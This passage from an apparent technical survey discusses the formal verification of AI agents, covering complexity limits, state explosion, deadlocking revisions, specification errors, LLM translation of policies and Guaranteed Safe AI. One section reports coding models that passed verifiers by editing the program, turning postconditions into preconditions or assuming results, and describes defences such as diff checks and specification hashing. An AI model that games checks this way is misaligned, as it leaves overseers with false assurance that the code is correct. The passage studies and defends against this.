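He also argues that supervision by a second AI fails, because an adequate supervisor must be general and self-modifying and so needs its own supervisor. This premise excludes the small, fixed proof checkers that many of the systems above use. With such a checker, the supervised agent can do the difficult work of finding the proof.

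### Are complex behaviours uncertifiable?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims that no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviours above some level of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A random text has high complexity because no program much shorter than the text can print it.

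Hasan proves that, for large enough n, a sound proof system cannot prove any statement of the form "behaviour x complies with the policy, and its complexity is above n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement, and then print x. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to store n. For large n this total is less than n, so the complexity of x would be below n, which contradicts the proved statement.

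The conclusion depends only on the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that a particular text has complexity above a certain limit, whether or not the text concerns a policy. The theorem therefore does not rule out a proof of "x complies" alone. Suppose a policy allows refunds of at most €100, and a request for an allowed amount contains a long, random message from the customer. The record of this request has high complexity, but one comparison proves that it complies. The same is true of any policy that an algorithm can check for each behaviour.

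For some policies, no algorithm can list all the compliant behaviours, so any sound proof system will fail to prove that some of them comply. This follows from older results, and the argument does not involve complexity. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each behaviour. This is sensible engineering, but it would not overcome such a limit, because his verifier already accepts every behaviour for which a proof exists.

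### Too many states

Ten agents with 20 states each have 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, joint states. A tool that checks a million states per second would need about four months to check them all, and an eleventh agent would make the search 20 times as long. The worst-case results for workflow nets and neural networks show that even a single component can be hard to analyse.

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the specification ignores. For example, reducing each agent to idle, waiting or working leaves ten agents with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states. The abstract model has to include every real execution, so if none of its executions breaks a safety rule, the real system doesn't either. But merging states creates executions that the real system cannot perform, which cause false alarms. The tool can then split the merged states that caused the alarm and search again. Abstraction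 can also hide a deadlock if the tool merges a stuck state with one that has a way out.

When ten agents with 20 states each are identical, a verifier can use symmetry to track only how many agents are in each state, which leaves about 20 million combinations. This method requires a specification that does not single out a particular agent, and it works less well during a gradual update. If one agent runs a new version that also has 20 states, about 138 million combinations remain. With five agents on each version, about 1.8 billion remain.

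Compositional reasoning checks each agent separately, using contracts that describe what the others will do. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, as long as the contracts stay small. But someone has to find the contracts, and if one is too weak, the proof fails even if the system is correct.

Agenra and the Trusted Safety Verifier use bounded search, which examines every execution up to a chosen length. It is good at finding faults that take few steps to reach, but gives no assurance about later ones. If any of ten agents can move at each step, six steps already have a million possible orders. The search proves a safety rule for all executions only if every reachable state can be reached within the chosen length.

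### Revisions that fail only together

Suppose a warehouse agent handles returned goods for the refund shop. In the old version, the refund agent sends "paid" without waiting for the goods, and the warehouse agent sends "received" as soon as they arrive. Two teams then make reasonable changes. The refund team makes its agent wait for "received" before paying, so that nobody gets a refund for goods they kept. The warehouse team makes its agent wait for "paid" before confirming receipt and restocking the goods, in case the shop refuses the refund and has to send them back.

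| Refund agent | Warehouse agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | Both messages go out |
| new | old | The warehouse confirms, then the shop pays |
| old | new | The shop pays, then the warehouse confirms |
| new | new | Each agent waits for the other forever |

Each team verifies its revised agent against the current version of the other team's agent, and both proofs are correct. But when the shop installs both revisions, no customer who returns goods gets a refund. This breaks no safety rule, so a monitor that checks only for prohibited actions reports nothing.

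Checking contracts can miss this deadlock too. Each new agent satisfies the contract "if the other agent's message arrives, I send mine", and both contracts still hold when neither agent sends anything. A proof that a refund eventually happens has to start with an agent that acts without waiting for the other.

A model checker finds this deadlock immediately if given both new versions, but it is hard to know which versions to combine. If ten agents each have one pending revision, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of old and new. The shop can instead accept revisions one at a time and check each against the versions then in service, which takes ten checks of the whole system. It then has to install them in that order. If it later withdraws only the third revision, it may create an unchecked combination.

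Errors or changes that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. *CAGE* (2026) proves that, for agents whose tools may return a wrong number, a wrong category or both, separate certificates for each kind of error do not guarantee safety when both occur. Suppose an agent may pay refunds directly up to €100 for established customers and €80 for new ones. The order system reports a €75 refund for an established customer, but the amount may be off by up to €10 and the customer may be new. If only the amount is wrong, the refund is at most €85, which is within the €100 limit. If only the category is wrong, the €75 refund is within the €80 limit. If both are wrong, the agent may pay €85 to a new customer, which exceeds the limit. Two revisions can interact similarly. If one adds a fee of up to €10 to each refund and the other lowers the limit from €100 to €80, a €75 refund passes a separate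 check of either change but can exceed the limit once both are in force.

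## How do we know the specification is right?

If the specification is wrong, a system can provably satisfy it and still do the wrong thing, even when the system is small enough to verify completely.

### One rule, four mistakes

Suppose the shop's handbook says that a manager must approve any refund above €100. An engineer writes this as

□((pay ∧ amount > 100) → approved)

and proves that the refund agent satisfies it. The proof is correct, but the agent can also compensate customers with vouchers. It can issue a €500 voucher without asking anyone, because the formula mentions only payments. The engineer has omitted a case.

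The word "refund" is also ambiguous. If a customer returns two €80 lamps from one order, the formula treats each payment as a separate refund, so the agent pays both without approval. If the handbook meant the total for an order, a manager should have approved the €160.

A formula can also hold vacuously, meaning that it holds only because its condition never arises. Suppose the engineer had written size = "large" instead of amount > 100, but the order system labels these refunds "high-value". No refund is ever "large", and an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so every agent satisfies the formula, including one that never consults a manager.

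Finally, the shop may lower the limit to €50 and update the handbook but not the formula. The agent keeps paying €80 refunds by itself, and each later revision passes the outdated check.

### Testing the specification

Most managers can't read temporal logic, but they can say whether the agent should pay for two €80 lamps without approval. An SMT solver can find such cases by searching for ones where two candidate formulas give different results, just as it can compare two permission policies. The manager's answer then determines which formula is right.

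Readable summaries help with larger policies. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes a text pattern for everything a cloud policy allows. A language model simplifies the pattern, and the tool rejects the simplification if it differs too much from the original. The tool can also summarise the difference between two versions of a policy. In a user study, the summaries raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. Reviewers can still overlook things they aren't shown, such as vouchers that the model leaves out.

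A vacuity check looks for at least one execution in which a rule's condition becomes true. It finds none for the mislabelled refunds. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds similar checks into a system that turns written requirements into Cedar policies. A language model writes a small condition for each requirement. The verifier then checks that each condition allows at least one request but not all, and that conditions that must hold together do not contradict one another. If they do, the system removes conditions one at a time until it isolates a minimal contradictory set. These checks catch only conditions that cannot be right, so a condition that allows a few wrong requests still passes.

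An engineer can test a specification by mutation, which means deliberately damaging the system and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds after the engineer deletes the approval step from the refund agent, the specification does not protect that step. If it also succeeds for a version that gives every customer a €500 voucher, the specification omits that case. Vatsa and colleagues removed a rule that banned downloads of unreleased music, and the verifier returned a request in which a producer downloads such a track. The small policy edits used to test Agenra served the same purpose. A proof that still succeeds after a mutation is not always a problem, since changing the wording of an email should not affect a payment rule.

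Simulation lets staff step through invented cases to see what the modelled agent would do, and they may notice that vouchers are missing. In replay, the shop evaluates the formula on real cases from last year's log and examines every case where the result differs from the managers' decision. If managers signed every voucher above €100, the omission becomes visible. The log also contains mistakes and decisions made under older rules, so someone has to explain each difference before changing the formula.

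The specification must also leave useful work possible. AutoCedar therefore gives each type of request a floor and, where the requirements set a limit, a ceiling:

floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

The floor contains requests that the policy must allow, and the ceiling excludes those it must deny. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) applies the same idea to testing. It counts a policy as correct only if the tests that should succeed do succeed, the tests that should fail do fail, and the code passes two checks.

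Someone has to compare the specification with the current handbook to catch a changed requirement. AutoCedar makes this easier by linking every condition to its source sentence. If a reviewer corrects one sentence, only the conditions derived from it need new approval, and AutoCedar then checks a new policy against the whole updated target. It cannot yet read an edited document, so a person has to enter the change as a correction.

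### Translation by language models

Language models can write a first version of the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand. They also measured how often two attempts by the same model had the same structure:

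| Model | Correct formulas | Pairs of attempts with the same structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super | 69% | 50% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 43% |

GPT 5.2 was the most accurate and the least consistent, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, but the kinds of error are still instructive.

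One requirement allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. Several models translated it as, in effect, "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This formula does not forbid the override when a condition does hold, so a system that permits it then also satisfies the formula. Only 17% of the translations were correct, and four of the six models failed in all five attempts. Because so many models made the mistake, comparing their answers would not reliably have exposed it.

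*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that "unless" was another misleading word in a study of 112 aerospace requirements. GPT-4o translated an "unless" clause as a simple negation, although it meant "until a condition occurs". *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on requests to change permissions and also found that wording mattered, with lower accuracy on more abstract requests. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% depending on the model.

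AutoCedar's evaluation separates errors in the specification from errors in the policy. Vatsa and colleagues prepared 200 cases, each with a known correct policy. AutoCedar completed 197, and all 197 policies passed the verifier, but only 178 matched the correct policy. In the other 19, the floor or ceiling was wrong, and in 16 of those the only error was a floor that required access the correct policy denies. Without AutoCedar's checks, the same language model matched the correct policy in 132 cases. The test requirements were probably easier than real ones, because a language model wrote them from structured descriptions.

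### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. A language model translates the policy into variables and logical rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the question and answer into those variables, and an SMT solver compares the translations. If they agree, the solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. If they disagree, the service reports the answer as ambiguous.

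Amazon's own researchers, An, Bayless and colleagues, tested the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They ran it three times on each of 563 questions and answers about policy documents, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved 179 answers, 10 of which were not valid.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Soundness" | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
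| Precision | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Recall | 169/1,131 valid answers | 14.9% |

"Soundness" here is a rate over all decisions, whereas a sound verifier never accepts a violation. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, so An and colleagues also report recall. For a customer who sees an approval, the relevant measure is precision. The paper's figure is 94.4%, which means about one approval in 18 was wrong. In an AWS blog post, Buliani and colleagues write that the flag was correct in over 99% of cases where the service marked an answer as valid. That is also a description of precision, but the figure is higher than the paper's.

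Requiring three matching translations cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Precision rose only from 92.2% to 94.4%. A language model that judged the answers directly, with extra time to reason, reached 92.7% and approved far more valid answers. All three translations use the same policy rules, so if the service has encoded the policy incorrectly, they can agree and still lead to the wrong verdict.

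People had not corrected the rules in that test. In a smaller one, An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%, though the researchers had used some of the questions while making corrections. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it doesn't specify whether this applies to those who still took the flight, so no translation method can settle that question.

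The service had also missed an exception. One rule denied refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. The solver reported that no passenger could be covered by both rules, which led the researchers to the faulty one.

### Consistency is not intent

Another common check translates a formula back into English and compares the result with the original text. This check can miss errors because two policies can differ even when their descriptions are almost the same. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers had a language model explain each of 587 AWS policies, rebuild the policy from the explanation alone, and then explain the rebuilt version. For reasoning models, the two explanations had average similarity scores of 91% to 96%. The share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests as the originals ranged from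 36% to 94%, depending on the model.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a stricter test, certifying a formula only if it is logically equivalent to at least one acceptable reading of the sentence. This excludes many mistakes, but "refund" has two acceptable readings in the lamp example, and a formula for either could pass. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares its translated rules with a language model's decisions on real conversations, and describes the result as a measure of consistency. To learn what the handbook's author meant, someone has to ask the author or compare the formula with decisions the author has approved.

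### Agents that change what the verifier checks

An agent can also pass a verifier by altering the program it was supposed to verify. In the SEVerA paper, Banerjee and colleagues warn that coding agents have made such changes, citing *DafnyPro* by Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026). In that study, the models received a finished program and were supposed to add only annotations, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true in every round of a loop.

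In the published example, the original program starts a variable b at a + 1. The model changed this to b = a and added the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n. With the original line, b would start at n + 1 whenever a equals n, so the invariant would fail immediately. The verifier accepted the altered program, but the proof did not apply to the original. Earlier checks that compared the programs as text missed some edits of this kind, which inflated reported success rates.

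DafnyPro stops this with a difference check. It uses Dafny's parser to remove the annotations from the model's answer, then compares the remaining code with the original. It rejects the answer if the two differ.

A revision is supposed to change the program, so an acceptance gate must protect the specification from changes. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) found that changing the specification was the most common way for models to cheat. One model turned every postcondition into a precondition, so the program could assume the results it was supposed to produce. The researchers' tool hashes each function's specification before and after the model's work and rejects any difference. The gate must also ban unproved assumptions, because a model can assume what it was meant to prove, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out.

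These protections do not fix a weak specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), some specifications mentioned a helper function that already computed the answer. Models earned full marks, without tampering, by calling that function instead of writing the intended algorithm.

An agent that proposes a revision should therefore not control its specification, just as it should not control the acceptance gate. If the agent finds a mistake in the specification, it should submit the correction separately, and someone else should decide on it before the gate considers the revision. AutoCedar sets its target before the model writes a policy and sends suspected conflicts back for review. However, it lets another language model act as reviewer, which carries the same risk as other model judges, and its evaluation did not test human review.

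### Can anyone specify safety in the physical world?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose safety guarantees for AI systems in general, including highly autonomous ones. Their approach combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model, so the guarantee depends on both the specification and the world model being adequate.

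Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong proof. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly objects to a proposal that relies on modelling biology, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

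Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not promise a failure rate of zero. The specification can instead limit the probability of harm. This answers the objection that the approach claims certainty, but the probability still comes from a model. That model may leave out something important, as the model of the tracking service left out outages.

A co-author of the position paper defended it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In the discussion that followed, a critic asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that includes every possible reaction. The objection is difficult to answer because if the model allows any reaction, almost no AI that talks to people is provably safe, but a narrower model may leave out the reaction that causes harm. Another participant thought much of the plan was unrealistic in the near term but considered it useful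 for software security.

Later results support that narrower use. Claude's proofs for open-source libraries show that AI can make proofs take much less work, as supporters had expected. Those proofs also need a world model, but it describes a processor, which engineers designed to follow written rules. Nobody has a comparable model of a living cell or a customer. The refund shop can prove that its software never pays more than €100 without a recorded approval, but not that a manager will refuse a persuasive but false claim.
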